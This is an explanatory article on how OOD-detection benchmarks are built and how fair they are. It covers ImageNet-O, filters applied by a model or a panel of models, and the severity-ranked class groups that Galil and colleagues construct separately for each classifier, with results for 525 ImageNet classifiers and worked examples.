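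The distortion would be small if most detectors failed on the same images. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that ResNet-50's failures carry over to other models and reveal shared weaknesses. They measured AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. This is roughly the share of flagged images that are OOD, averaged over thresholds. Guessing gives 16.7%, because one in six of their test images was OOD. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, the larger ResNet-152 scored 18.0%, and the best model, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 24.8%.

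Galil and colleagues later scored 525 classifiers on ImageNet-O and found that ResNet-50 did worst and many others did quite well. They concluded that the set is strongly biased and that a model's score on it does not reflect its true ability to detect unseen classes.

ResNet-50 was not last in the original results, where five older or smaller networks had a lower AUPR, including AlexNet at 15.4% and ResNet-18 at 15.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues used a different measure and only 200 ID classes, which may explain the disagreement. Even if the test set puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, a weak enough network can do worse without that disadvantage.

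The handicap also affects comparisons between confidence functions. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) used ImageNet-O to compare several detection methods on ResNet-50 itself. This puts softmax response at a disadvantage, because the images were chosen for their high softmax response. But other functions don't automatically have an advantage on other classifiers. Hendrycks and colleagues tried max-logit on more than ten models and found it slightly worse than softmax response.

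### Swapping the filter

ImageNet-O has only one filter model, so its results can't fully separate the effect of the filter from the quality of ResNet-50. A cleaner experiment would build many test sets from the same data, each with a different filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues did this with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They used each model in turn to filter four datasets, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

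Two of the datasets, MNLI and SNLI, ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, contain multiple-choice questions about common sense. The filter is a version of an algorithm called AFLite, and it works as follows:

1. Train the filter model on a small part of the training data, then record its internal features for every training and test example.
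2. Fit a simple classifier to the features of a random part of the training examples. Use it to predict the labels of the other training examples and of all the test examples. Do this 64 times with different random parts.
3. Remove every test example that at least 75% of the simple classifiers, or 48 of the 64, labeled correctly. Remove the easiest training examples by the same standard, up to a fixed limit.
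4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on what remains, and stop when a round removes fewer training examples than the limit or the training set reaches its minimum size.

The test examples that remain after filtering form the filtered set. The researchers did not use any test examples to fit the simple classifiers. They also trained the models they scored separately from the copies they used as filters, so a model and its filter shared only their pretrained starting point. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

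Filtering with a stronger model generally produced a harder test set. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. Random guessing would score about a third. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice datasets, where most models stayed far above chance.

The models' ranking also changed from one filter to another, especially on MNLI and SNLI with strong filters. On the multiple-choice datasets, models that did well on the full test still tended to do well after filtering, although their exact order varied.

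Models that shared a base with the filter were at an extra disadvantage. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test set with its rank on the set filtered by its own base. No model rose, and all fell several places except the weakest, which were already at the bottom.

ANLI, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool a particular model, shows signs of the same penalty. In the two rounds written to fool RoBERTa-large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored around chance. This evidence is more limited because few such datasets exist.

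The filters also disproportionately kept examples on which people disagreed. Five people had labeled each MNLI and SNLI test example. On average, 88.5% of the labels agreed in the full MNLI set, compared with 73.2% in the set left by the strongest filter. Agreement was about 91% among the examples removed in the first round.

Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the contentious examples were hard, ambiguous or mislabeled. Accuracy treats all three alike because it counts only the majority label as correct. The equivalent problem in OOD detection arises when an image labeled as an unseen class shows an object from a known class. A good detector will accept the image as known with high confidence, so a filter that selects confident errors will tend to collect such images.

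### Bias or noise

Phang and colleagues offer another explanation for the unstable rankings. As the filter gets stronger, a larger share of the remaining examples is too hard for any of the models, and their scores fall close together near chance. On the hardest MNLI and SNLI sets, the scores were between about 35% and 45%. A few more correct answers can then move a model several places in the ranking, even if the filter favors no model.

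Noise could explain much of the reshuffling, but not the penalty for sharing a base with the filter. Noise would move some models in the middle of the ranking up and others down, whereas no model moved up when its own base was the filter.

Newer work has found both effects. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) studied MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a broad exam-style test called MMLU. Its builders removed questions that more than half of a panel of eight models answered correctly. Li ranked 75 models on the original four-option questions that survived and compared this ranking with their ranking on all the questions. Five of the 75 models were on the panel, but none was derived from it.

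Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order. Random sets with the same number of questions per subject typically changed the order of 16 to 39 pairs. But most of the excess came from models that scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range of 1 to 8 for random sets.

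Li then added 79 models derived from members of the panel. This time, 36 reversals were too large to attribute to chance. In every one, the model that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, and four of the panel's eight models were from the Llama-2 line. MMLU-Pro's questions were also reviewed after filtering, and Li could not separate the effects of the filtering and the review.

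Filtering by model results doesn't always disturb a ranking. BigCodeBench-Hard keeps programming tasks that fewer than half of a panel of models solved. When Li compared it with the full benchmark, 935 of 11,628 pairs of models changed order, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random subsets of the same size. The instability that Phang and colleagues found is therefore most worrying when filtering pushes scores close to chance, or when the models under test include some related to the model used for filtering.

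### Finding the worst cases for each detector

In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested whether OOD detectors fail on the same images. They searched for each detector's worst cases separately, then ran the other detectors on them. They studied more than a dozen detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs of house numbers and faces as the OOD data.

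They made new OOD images in three ways: by rotating, shifting or otherwise distorting existing ones, by changing their colors, and by using an image generator trained on the OOD data. Each search began at a random setting of the distortion, color change or generator. At each of 2,000 steps, it tried a small random change and tended to keep changes that made the detector more confident that the image was ID. It sometimes accepted a change that made the detector less confident, which helped it avoid getting stuck on a local worst case. The most ID-like image from each of the 5,000 searches went into the test set.

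The table gives AUROC for four detectors on the original OOD images and on the worst cases from the image generator. CSI compares images using features learned without class labels. OE (outlier exposure) trains a classifier to be less confident on an extra collection of OOD images. ATOM also trains on extra OOD images and concentrates on the hard ones.

| Detector | House numbers, original | House numbers, worst cases | Faces, original | Faces, worst cases |
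|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.484 |
| OE | 0.997 | 0.620 | 0.992 | 0.736 |
| ATOM | 0.996 | 0.616 | 0.998 | 0.771 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.993 | 0.169 | 0.796 | 0.046 |

All four detectors score almost perfectly on the original house numbers, but their worst-case scores differ greatly. Mahalanobis distance did badly even though the researchers had tuned it on 1,000 house-number images. CSI had the highest worst-case score on house numbers, and ATOM had the highest on faces. The generator sometimes produced noise instead of a realistic picture, and the researchers kept those images because they were still clearly OOD. The scores may therefore include some failures on images that a camera would rarely produce.

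Images found by attacking other detectors also fooled Mahalanobis distance and NAE, a detector based on how well a network can reconstruct an image. Images that fooled one detector were more likely to fool another of similar design, as with OE and three other detectors that also rely on a classifier's softmax response. But OE and CSI, which work quite differently, each detected the other's worst cases.

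These results support part of the original case for ImageNet-O, since some weaknesses are shared. They also suggest that a test set built from ResNet-50's failures will be hardest for detectors that work like ResNet-50 with softmax response. Yoon and colleagues used small images and mostly other kinds of detector, so their results don't show how large this effect is on ImageNet.

### Choosing a fairer filter

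The simplest remedy is to filter with a model that is not in the comparison. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a filtered set's difficulty with the model that filtered it. In OOD detection this rule would often exclude ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues chose it as a filter because so many researchers use it, but for the same reason it and closely related models are likely to appear in later comparisons.

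An outside filter can also be too weak for the models under test. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukrainian judges' exams and tried to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, in eight random orders, and removed each question the model got right at least five times.

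On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku scored 20.4% without seeing the question, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter was adequate for 14 of the 18 outside models, but the other four, which included some of the strongest, still did much better than their habit of favoring certain answer positions would predict. A filter measures difficulty only for its own model, so images that are hard for ResNet-50 may be easy for a better detector.

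Another remedy is to pool the errors of several models. Suppose we keep every image that A or B from the earlier example gets wrong. There are 320 such images, and A and B each fail on 62.5% of them, so the selection doesn't favor either one. C fails on 31%, which correctly ranks it ahead of both. But a fourth detector, D, might make 200 errors overall, with only 80 of them in the pool. It would then fail on 25% of the pooled images and rank ahead of C, despite making twice as many errors as C on the full set. Pooling therefore favors detectors whose errors fall mostly outside the pool.

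Li proves a general version of this for panels that keep a question when few enough members answer it correctly. Replacing one member with an outside model changes the set only on questions where the other members' answers don't settle whether to keep the question and only one of the two models is correct. Of these questions, the original panel keeps those the member got wrong and drops those it got right. A member's own vote can therefore never raise its score, provided the same answers are used for filtering and scoring.

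The penalty for membership was smaller with larger panels. On BigCodeBench, it was 4.07 percentage points with a panel of eight models and 0.39 points with a panel of 96. On MMLU, it was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64. Li drew these panels at random, while real benchmark builders choose theirs.

Larger panels don't remove the effect of related models. On MMLU, the other members of a model's line lowered its score by a further 0.25 to 1.26 points, and this effect didn't shrink steadily as the panels grew. On BigCodeBench, even models that never voted scored 0.66 points lower, relative to comparable models, when four of the eight places went to their line than when those places were spread over more lines. For OOD detection, this suggests choosing a panel with varied classifiers and confidence functions, since similar detectors share more failures.

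Testers can also leave each model out of the group of models used to build its test set. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, sorts its questions into easy, medium and hard using the results of 17 models. To report one model's results on the hard questions, it sorts the questions again using only the other 16. A version for OOD detectors would first have to convert confidences to ranks, because softmax responses and logits have different scales. Related models would still influence each other's groups, and each detector would be tested on a slightly different set.

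The last option is to filter the test data separately for each detector, as Yoon and colleagues did with generated images. Galil and colleagues do this with whole classes, grouped by severity level. They also rebuild the groups for each confidence function, because groups built with softmax response might give other functions an unfair advantage. Each detector is then tested on its own difficult cases instead of those chosen using another model. However, a difference between two scores may come from the images as well as from the detectors.

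None of these remedies deals with bad labels. Phang and colleagues note that combining filters would still favor contentious examples, because every strong filter they tried did. ImageNet-O's 2,000 images were few enough to check by hand, but separate test sets for hundreds of detectors can draw on almost any image in ImageNet-21k, which leaves far more to check.

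## How severity-ranked class groups are built for one model

Galil and colleagues automate the building of a separate test set for each detector. Their program takes a classifier f, a confidence function κ and a large pool of unseen classes. It sorts the classes by how confident the detector is on them, then picks eleven groups of classes, which they call severity levels. Level 0, where the detector's average confidence is lowest, should be the easiest test and level 10 the hardest. The procedure has six steps:

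1. Remove from the pool every class that overlaps with a training class.
2. Draw 200 images at random from each remaining class. Use 150 as estimation images and 50 as test images.
3. Run the detector on the estimation images and average its confidence for each class. This average is the class's severity score.
4. Sort the classes from the lowest severity score to the highest. Slide a window along this order one class at a time, with as many classes in the window as there are training classes.
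5. Take the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and every further tenth percentile, up to the 100th, as severity levels 0 to 10.
6. For each level, compute the AUROC between the ID images and the level's test images.

The first two steps don't use the detector, so one filtered pool can serve every ImageNet-1k classifier. The pool can come from any large dataset with class labels. Galil and colleagues say it should ideally represent the classes a model may encounter in use, and they take it from ImageNet-21k for ImageNet-1k classifiers.

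### Filtering the pool

Galil and colleagues first remove the training classes and every class above or below them in WordNet. Classes that only share a parent with a training class stay in the pool, so it can include a bear species that ImageNet-1k lacks. Such close relatives are likely to be among the hardest unseen classes.

Two more filters deal with overlaps that the hierarchy doesn't show. One removes classes that are part of the same object as a training class, or that contain it. For example, pool balls and pool tables are separate classes, but most pictures of one also show the other. The other removes duplicates such as "hen", which is a class in ImageNet-1k and appears again in ImageNet-21k under a different ID.

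All these filters work on labels and miss some overlaps. WordNet doesn't place "police dog" above or below any other dog class, although most "police dog" pictures show German shepherds, a training class. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who give this example, found known classes in 38.2% of 400 images they sampled from the filtered data.

How different two classes need to be depends on the task, so Galil and colleagues make two further filters optional. The first concerns animals that look alike but that an expert could tell apart. For example, the monarch butterfly is a training class, and the viceroy, which is not, looks almost the same except for a black line across its hindwing. Every classifier in the study labeled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

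Galil and colleagues keep such animals in the pool by default, as extremely hard unseen classes, because they are different species, but users can remove them. Accepting a viceroy as a monarch would be a mistake in a butterfly survey but might not matter in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

The second optional filter concerns manufactured objects that look alike but have different uses. For example, a billiard cue ball looks much like a ping-pong ball. Someone unfamiliar with one of the games could easily confuse them in a picture, and even an expert might have trouble, because the difference is in how people use them.

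Both options mainly affect the top of the ranking. Detectors tend to assign high confidence to look-alike classes, so removing these classes makes level 10 easier and moves other classes up in their place.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, used an earlier version of the procedure. They removed the training classes, the classes above and below them in WordNet, and every class with fewer than 200 images. This left 12,563 classes, about 60% of the ImageNet-21k classes outside ImageNet-1k. The final 2023 version also filters out part-whole pairs and duplicates, which should make its pool somewhat smaller. The calculations below use the 2022 counts.

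### Scoring and sorting the classes

The minimum of 200 images comes from the sizes of the two samples. ImageNet's validation set, which supplies the ID images for the test, has 50 images of each training class. Galil and colleagues use 50 test images of each unseen class to match, and another 150 to estimate how hard the class is. For an unseen class y, the severity score is

s(y | f, κ) = [κ(x₁) + κ(x₂) + … + κ(x₁₅₀)] / 150

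where x₁ to x₁₅₀ are the estimation images of that class. The symbols after the bar show that the score belongs to one classifier and one confidence function. If κ is softmax response, a severity score of 0.7 means that the classifier gives its chosen label an average probability of 70% on these images, although every such label is wrong.

The score only approximates a class's difficulty, because mean confidence is not the same as AUROC and an average over 150 images has some sampling error.

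Galil and colleagues rank and test each class on separate images, which prevents one kind of bias. If they used the same images for both, a class might reach level 10 because a few of its pictures happened to get unusually high confidence, and those same pictures would lower the detector's AUROC at that level. With new test images, chance can still put a class at the wrong level, but the pictures that put it there don't also distort the score.

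Sorting the classes by severity also puts the windows in order of severity. The 2022 version defines a group's severity as the average of its classes' severity scores. Moving the window up one place drops its lowest-scoring class and adds one that scores at least as high as the rest, so the average can't fall.

### From windows to severity levels

The first window covers places 1 to 1,000 in the order, the second covers places 2 to 1,001, and so on. With 12,563 classes, the number of windows is

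12,563 − 1,000 + 1 = 11,564

The first window starts at place 1 and the last at place 11,564. The eleven levels are evenly spaced across this range, so each starts about 1,156 places after the one before it.

| Severity level | Places in the detector's order (approximate) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,157 to 2,156 |
| 5 | 5,782 to 6,781 |
| 9 | 10,408 to 11,407 |
| 10 | 11,564 to 12,563 |

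Each window is only 1,000 classes wide, so levels don't overlap, and about 156 classes fall between each neighboring pair. The ten gaps contain 1,563 classes in all, so about one class in eight belongs to no level for a given detector, though it may well belong to one for another detector. Neighboring levels would overlap only if the extra filters in the final version removed more than 1,563 classes.

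The validation set has 50,000 images. Each level also has 50,000 test images, 50 from each of its 1,000 classes, so the AUROC of a level is the plain average of the AUROCs of its classes.

### A worked example

A small example with invented severity scores shows how the same class can be placed at different levels. It uses ten unseen classes, two detectors and windows of three classes.

| Unseen class | Severity for A | Place for A | Severity for B | Place for B |
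|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterfall | 0.20 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Ladder | 0.28 | 2 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Spaghetti | 0.35 | 3 | 0.66 | 7 |
| Cactus | 0.42 | 4 | 0.71 | 8 |
| Chandelier | 0.50 | 5 | 0.44 | 4 |
| Gravestone | 0.55 | 6 | 0.36 | 3 |
| Fur seal | 0.65 | 7 | 0.80 | 9 |
| Doughnut | 0.76 | 8 | 0.58 | 6 |
| Cue ball | 0.82 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Viceroy | 0.90 | 10 | 0.88 | 10 |

Each detector has 10 − 3 + 1 = 8 windows. A's first window contains waterfall, ladder and spaghetti, with an average severity of 0.28. Its second drops waterfall and adds cactus, which raises the average to 0.35.

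Eight windows are too few for eleven levels, so we use three levels, at the 0th, 50th and 100th percentiles. The easy level is the first window and the hard level is the eighth. The 50th percentile falls between the fourth and fifth windows, and we use the fourth for the middle level.

| Level | Places | Classes for A | Classes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 to 3 | Waterfall, ladder, spaghetti | Waterfall, cue ball, gravestone |
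| Middle | 4 to 6 | Cactus, chandelier, gravestone | Chandelier, ladder, doughnut |
| Hard | 8 to 10 | Doughnut, cue ball, viceroy | Cactus, fur seal, viceroy |

The cue ball is in the hard level for A and the easy level for B. The viceroy is in the hard level for both. The fur seal is in B's hard level but not in A's test, because it ranks seventh for A, between the middle and hard levels.

The last step uses the test images. Suppose that the detectors have these AUROCs on the five classes that appear in either hard group:

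| Unseen class | AUROC of A | AUROC of B |
|---|---|---|
| Viceroy | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cue ball | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Doughnut | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Fur seal | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Cactus | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A's score at the hard level is 0.63, the average for viceroy, cue ball and doughnut. B's is 0.67, the average for viceroy, fur seal and cactus. Viceroy is the only class that counts towards both scores.

Real classes also change level from one classifier to another. Galil and colleagues report that most unseen classes appear at each of the eleven levels for at least one of their 525 classifiers. The exceptions include a few classes, such as the viceroy, that reach level 10 for most or even all of the classifiers.

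This shows that no single order of difficulty suits every classifier. It is weaker evidence of how much two good classifiers usually disagree, because one unusual model among the 525 is enough to put a class at an unexpected level.

Galil and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2022 that the classes chosen at each level, combined across 484 classifiers, covered the entire filtered pool. They also reported that every classifier placed certain classes at level 10. These claims can't both be true, because the levels don't overlap, so a class that is always at level 10 never appears at level 0. The later wording, "most", avoids the contradiction.

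The 2022 version also found that classifiers can make the same specific mistakes. For example, 105 of them labeled one picture of a viceroy as a fox squirrel.

### Why the groups have 1,000 classes

Galil and colleagues chose groups of 1,000 classes so that each OOD test set would be the same size as the ID set. This balance doesn't affect AUROC, which stays the same if every OOD image appears twice. It would matter for measures such as accuracy or AUPR, which change with the proportion of OOD images.

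Group size affects how extreme the top and bottom levels are. With 1,000 classes per group, level 10 contains the hardest 8% of the pool. With 100, it would contain the hardest 0.8%, which would show more clearly how badly a detector can fail. But the eleven levels would use only 1,100 of the 12,563 classes, and each level would have 5,000 test images instead of 50,000.

Windows can hold up to 1,142 classes without overlapping, so groups of 1,000 come close to using the whole pool. With windows of 2,000 classes, neighboring levels would start about 1,056 places apart and share about 944 classes.

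Galil and colleagues sometimes summarize a detector by its mean AUROC over all eleven levels. This mean covers 11,000 of the 12,563 classes, and the missing ones come from evenly spaced gaps in the order. It should therefore be close to the detector's AUROC on the entire pool, and the pool is the same for every detector. This makes the mean useful for comparing detectors, because fitting the groups to each detector changes it much less than it changes the scores at single levels.

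### Why each group contains similar classes

Nobody can test every possible group of 1,000 classes. Groups could be drawn at random instead of with the sliding window, but nearly all of them would be equally hard. If the severity scores of single classes had a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the average severity of a random group of 1,000 would have a standard deviation of about 0.006, and almost every group would fall within 0.02 of the average for the pool.

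Sliding a window along the sorted classes gives groups that differ much more. The first window has the lowest average severity score of any possible group of 1,000, and the last has the highest. The 2022 version calls the procedure "heuristic" and says it was chosen for simplicity. The final version adds that the procedure groups classes with similar severity scores.

A percentile therefore describes a group's position among the windows, which are a tiny and unusual selection of all possible groups. Level 9 is harder than 90% of the windows and nearly all randomly drawn groups.

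A detector would normally be used on a mixture of easy and hard classes, which no single level represents. Because AUROC averages over classes, a user who can guess the mixture can combine the scores from different levels. If half of the unseen images come from classes like those at level 2 and half from classes like those at level 8, the expected AUROC is roughly the average of the two scores.

Galil and colleagues also suggest choosing which levels to focus on according to the application. For an entertainment app, where mistakes do little harm, performance at the middle level may matter more than performance at the hardest. For a medical system, level 10 may matter most.

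### Why the levels use percentiles

Defining the levels by fixed severity scores, such as above 0.8 for the top level, would not work well across detectors. Softmax responses and logits have different scales, so a cut-off for one would be meaningless for the other. The groups would also vary in size, since an overconfident classifier might have thousands of classes above 0.8 and a less confident one might have none.

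With percentiles, every detector gets eleven groups of the same size, but the levels describe only relative difficulty. If one detector has an AUROC of 0.85 on its hardest 1,000 classes and another has 0.55, both groups are still level 10. By contrast, the levels of Long and colleagues and the near and far groups that Zhang and colleagues use contain the same images for every detector, regardless of how hard those images are for it.

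Percentiles also depend on the other classes in the pool. If we added 5,000 very easy classes to the 12,563, level 10 would stay the same, but level 5 would move down to classes that used to be around level 3. "Median difficulty" therefore means the median among ImageNet-21k classes that passed the filters and had at least 200 images, which may be quite different from the median among the things a particular camera will see.

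### Why each confidence function gets new groups

Groups built with softmax response could give other confidence functions an unfair advantage, so Galil and colleagues repeated the procedure for every combination of classifier and confidence function κ.

The toy detectors show how large this advantage can be. A and B could be one classifier with two confidence functions.

| Test classes | AUROC of A | AUROC of B | B's lead |
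|---|---|---|---|
| A's hard group | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| B's hard group | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.06 |
| Each detector's own hard group | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

If A is the original method and B the new one, B looks far better than A on A's groups but worse than A on B's groups. Testing each method on its own group avoids putting only one at a disadvantage, but the lead of 0.04 then reflects a change of classes as well as method.

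The functions Galil and colleagues tested this way include max-logit, ODIN, entropy and Monte Carlo dropout. Entropy measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probability over the labels. It is highest when the classifier is least certain, so they reversed its sign to get a confidence. For Monte Carlo dropout, they ran the classifier 30 times on each image with random parts of the network switched off, then took the entropy of the averaged probabilities. They also built new groups for CLIP, using the similarity between an image and the closest class name as κ.

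Some of these extra rankings add little computation. Softmax response, max-logit and entropy are all computed from the same logits, so one run over the estimation images (about 1.9 million on the 2022 counts) is enough for all three. Monte Carlo dropout needs 30 runs over the same images.

Galil and colleagues have published class groups for their 525 classifiers, along with code that builds groups for any other ImageNet-1k classifier. The published groups use softmax response, so a researcher testing a new confidence function on one of these classifiers has to rank the classes again.

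## What 525 classifiers scored on their own class groups

Galil and colleagues ran this procedure on 525 ImageNet-1k classifiers from the public collections torchvision and timm, with softmax response as the confidence function. They computed an AUROC for each classifier at each of its own eleven levels. This seems to be the only large measurement with model-specific groups. All the classifiers date from 2022 or earlier, so the results are now more useful for learning how to choose classes than for finding the best classifier.

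### Scores from level 0 to level 10

Every classifier's AUROC fell as the level rose, and at level 10 the scores were close to 0.5, the score for random guessing. This was expected because the procedure fills the high levels with classes that get high confidence, and new images of those classes should get high confidence too.

The scores fell so far that, on its hardest 1,000 classes, a typical classifier could barely tell unseen images from images of its own training classes. Apart from a few look-alikes such as the viceroy, the hardest classes differ from one classifier to another, so two classifiers with the same score at level 10 may have been tested on quite different images.

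ViT-L/32-384, a large vision transformer that cuts a 384-pixel image into patches 32 pixels wide, ranked first at every level. In 2022, Galil and colleagues tested 484 classifiers, and ViT-L/16-384, which uses smaller patches, ranked first at every level. The later study covered 41 more classifiers and filtered the pool more strictly, and either change might explain the new winner.

How well vision transformers did depended on how they were trained. Several training methods produced classifiers that beat every other design, while others produced unremarkable ones, even with a similar amount of data. Larger models tended to do better in some families, including the vision transformers and ResNets, and worse in others, such as Twins and Res2Net.

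### How the ranking changes between levels

Each level gives its own ranking of the classifiers. Galil and colleagues compared these rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives the results for six of the eleven levels.

| Level | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.928 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.690 | 0.376 |
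| 2 | 0.928 | 1 | 0.955 | 0.883 | 0.779 | 0.461 |
| 5 | 0.846 | 0.955 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.576 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.883 | 0.963 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.675 |
| 9 | 0.690 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.812 |
| 10 | 0.376 | 0.461 | 0.576 | 0.675 | 0.812 | 1 |

Neighboring levels in the middle agree even more closely, at about 0.99. To see what these numbers mean in places gained and lost, let d be the difference between a classifier's places in two rankings of n classifiers. If there are no ties, the correlation is

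ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Solving for the typical size of d, as a root mean square, gives

typical d = √[(1 − ρ)(n² − 1) / 6]

Among the 525 classifiers, the typical change in rank is about 18 places between levels 5 and 6, where ρ is 0.993. It is 93 places between levels 9 and 10, and 169 between levels 0 and 10. If two rankings were unrelated, the typical change would be 214 places.

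Galil and colleagues conclude that a few levels are usually enough to choose a classifier, as long as the confidence function stays the same. Their figures support this for levels 0 to 9, where every level's ranking has a correlation of at least 0.846 with the ranking at level 5. But the correlation falls to 0.576 at level 10, so a tester who used only level 5 would learn little about how classifiers rank on the hardest classes.

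The advice works much better if level 10 is one of the few levels tested. If a tester uses levels 1, 8 and 10, each of the other eight levels has a correlation of at least 0.944 with one of these three. Someone who expects to meet few look-alike classes in use could leave out level 10 and lose little.

The ranking at level 10 may be odd partly because scores near chance are close together, so small errors can move a classifier many places. That can't be the whole explanation, because one property still helps predict the order there: how well a classifier's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones on ID images. Galil and colleagues measure this with a separate AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one.

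Across all 525 classifiers, this ability correlated with OOD detection at 0.4 to 0.5, and it was the best predictor tested at level 10. Plain accuracy was the better predictor at levels 0 to 8, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.73, but was much less predictive at levels 9 and 10.

Among the most accurate fifth of the classifiers, the correlation for accuracy dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43, as expected, since these classifiers differ less in accuracy. The correlation for separating right answers from wrong ones rose to between 0.54 and 0.77. Someone choosing between good classifiers without any OOD images would therefore do better to compare how well they separate right answers from wrong ones than to compare their accuracy.

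### Results that depend on the level

The choice of level can change how a model compares with others, and CLIP is the clearest example. The best CLIP model in the study, ResNet-50x64, had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models, even though it wasn't trained on ImageNet-1k's labels. Its advantage shrank as the level rose, and at level 10 it scored below the median.

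CLIP's result at level 10 also depends more on the model-specific groups than its mean does. The mean covers nearly the whole pool, so CLIP's lead there is close to a result on a shared set. At level 10, CLIP's score comes from the classes that were hardest for CLIP, while the median comes from classes that were hardest for other models.

Three ResNet-50 networks had the same design but different training. One had standard training on ImageNet-1k, one also learned from unlabeled images, and one had CLIP's training on images and text. The CLIP version scored best up to level 6, by a wide margin at the low levels, and then fell behind.

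Galil and colleagues suspect that the class names are responsible. CLIP compares an image with the text of each known class, and "viceroy butterfly" shares a word with "monarch butterfly". Butterflies that look less like a monarch might also score highly because they are butterflies. An ordinary classifier is not given the names and would confuse only species that look alike. The guess is plausible, but they did not test it, which they could have done by changing the names, for example.

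The benefits of different training methods also varied with the level. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of classifiers that differed only in training method. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another's outputs, gave the largest gain at most levels above 3. At levels 0 to 3, pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped more. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made little difference at any level.

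They then replaced softmax response with four other confidence functions and built new class groups for each one. The percentages in the table are relative changes in AUROC, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.55 would be a gain of 10%.

| Replacement for softmax response | General effect | Differences between levels and models |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Helps most classifiers and harms some | Adds 0.4% for ViT-L/32-384 at level 0 and 9% at level 10; for some other models the effect worsens as the level rises |
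| Max-logit | Harms most classifiers | Helps vision transformers, adding 10.6% for ViT-L/32-384 |
| Entropy | Helps in most cases | The median classifier gains at every level except 7, 8 and 9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Helps | Gains are largest at the low levels |

A tester who tried ODIN on ViT-L/32-384 only at level 0 would probably decide it wasn't worth the trouble, but would call it a large improvement at level 10. Someone who tried max-logit only on vision transformers would recommend it, even though it makes most other classifiers worse. ViT-L/32-384 with max-logit was the best detector in the study.

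ODIN has two settings. Galil and colleagues tried a range of values on seven classifiers, kept those that most improved the mean AUROC over all levels, and used them for every classifier. Some of the losses may therefore come from poorly fitting settings, and Galil and colleagues expect ODIN to do better when tuned for a particular model and level.

Most of the benefit of Monte Carlo dropout seems to come from its use of entropy, since it was only slightly better than entropy alone at most levels. In 2022, Galil and colleagues also found that it made all eleven networks they tested worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on ID images. MobileNetV3 Large's AUROC for this task, for example, fell from 86.9% to 86.1%. So the best confidence function for unseen classes may not be the best one for catching a classifier's mistakes on known classes.

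Each confidence function has its own groups, so these gains reflect a change in both the classes and the method. Galil and colleagues give a formal argument that scores at the two extreme levels are comparable, but it does not cover the levels in between.

### What equal scores can hide

Much of the close agreement between neighboring middle levels is built into the procedure, which sorts the classes by difficulty for each classifier. Apart from small errors in the sorting, a classifier's score at level 5 has to lie between its scores at levels 4 and 6. The correlation of 0.993 between levels 5 and 6 therefore doesn't show that the ranking hardly depends on which classes a tester picks, even though the two levels have no classes in common for any one classifier.

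The levels leave out some information. In an invented example, half the classes in the pool are animals and half are objects. Detector A has an AUROC of 0.95 on every animal class and 0.65 on every object class, and detector B has the reverse.

| Test | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Own level 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Own level 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Shared set of animals | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Shared set of objects | 0.65 | 0.95 |
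| Shared sample of the whole pool | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Detectors A and B tie at all eleven levels, but A suits a wildlife survey and B suits a warehouse because different classes are hard for each. Level scores show how a detector's easy and hard classes are distributed, but not which classes they are. The published class groups list them, so anyone with a particular use in mind should look at the groups as well as the scores.

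It would help to know how the rankings at each level compare with a ranking on one common sample of the pool. Nobody seems to have measured this for the 525 classifiers, but the correlations allow a rough estimate. Take each classifier's average place over the eleven levels. The correlation between that average and the ranking at one level is

(sum of that level's row) / √(sum of the whole table)

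On the full table of eleven levels, this gives 0.99 for level 5, 0.88 for level 0 and 0.65 for level 10. The mean AUROC over the levels is close to the AUROC on the whole pool, so a large random sample of the pool would probably rank the classifiers in much the same order as level 5 and in a rather different order from level 10.

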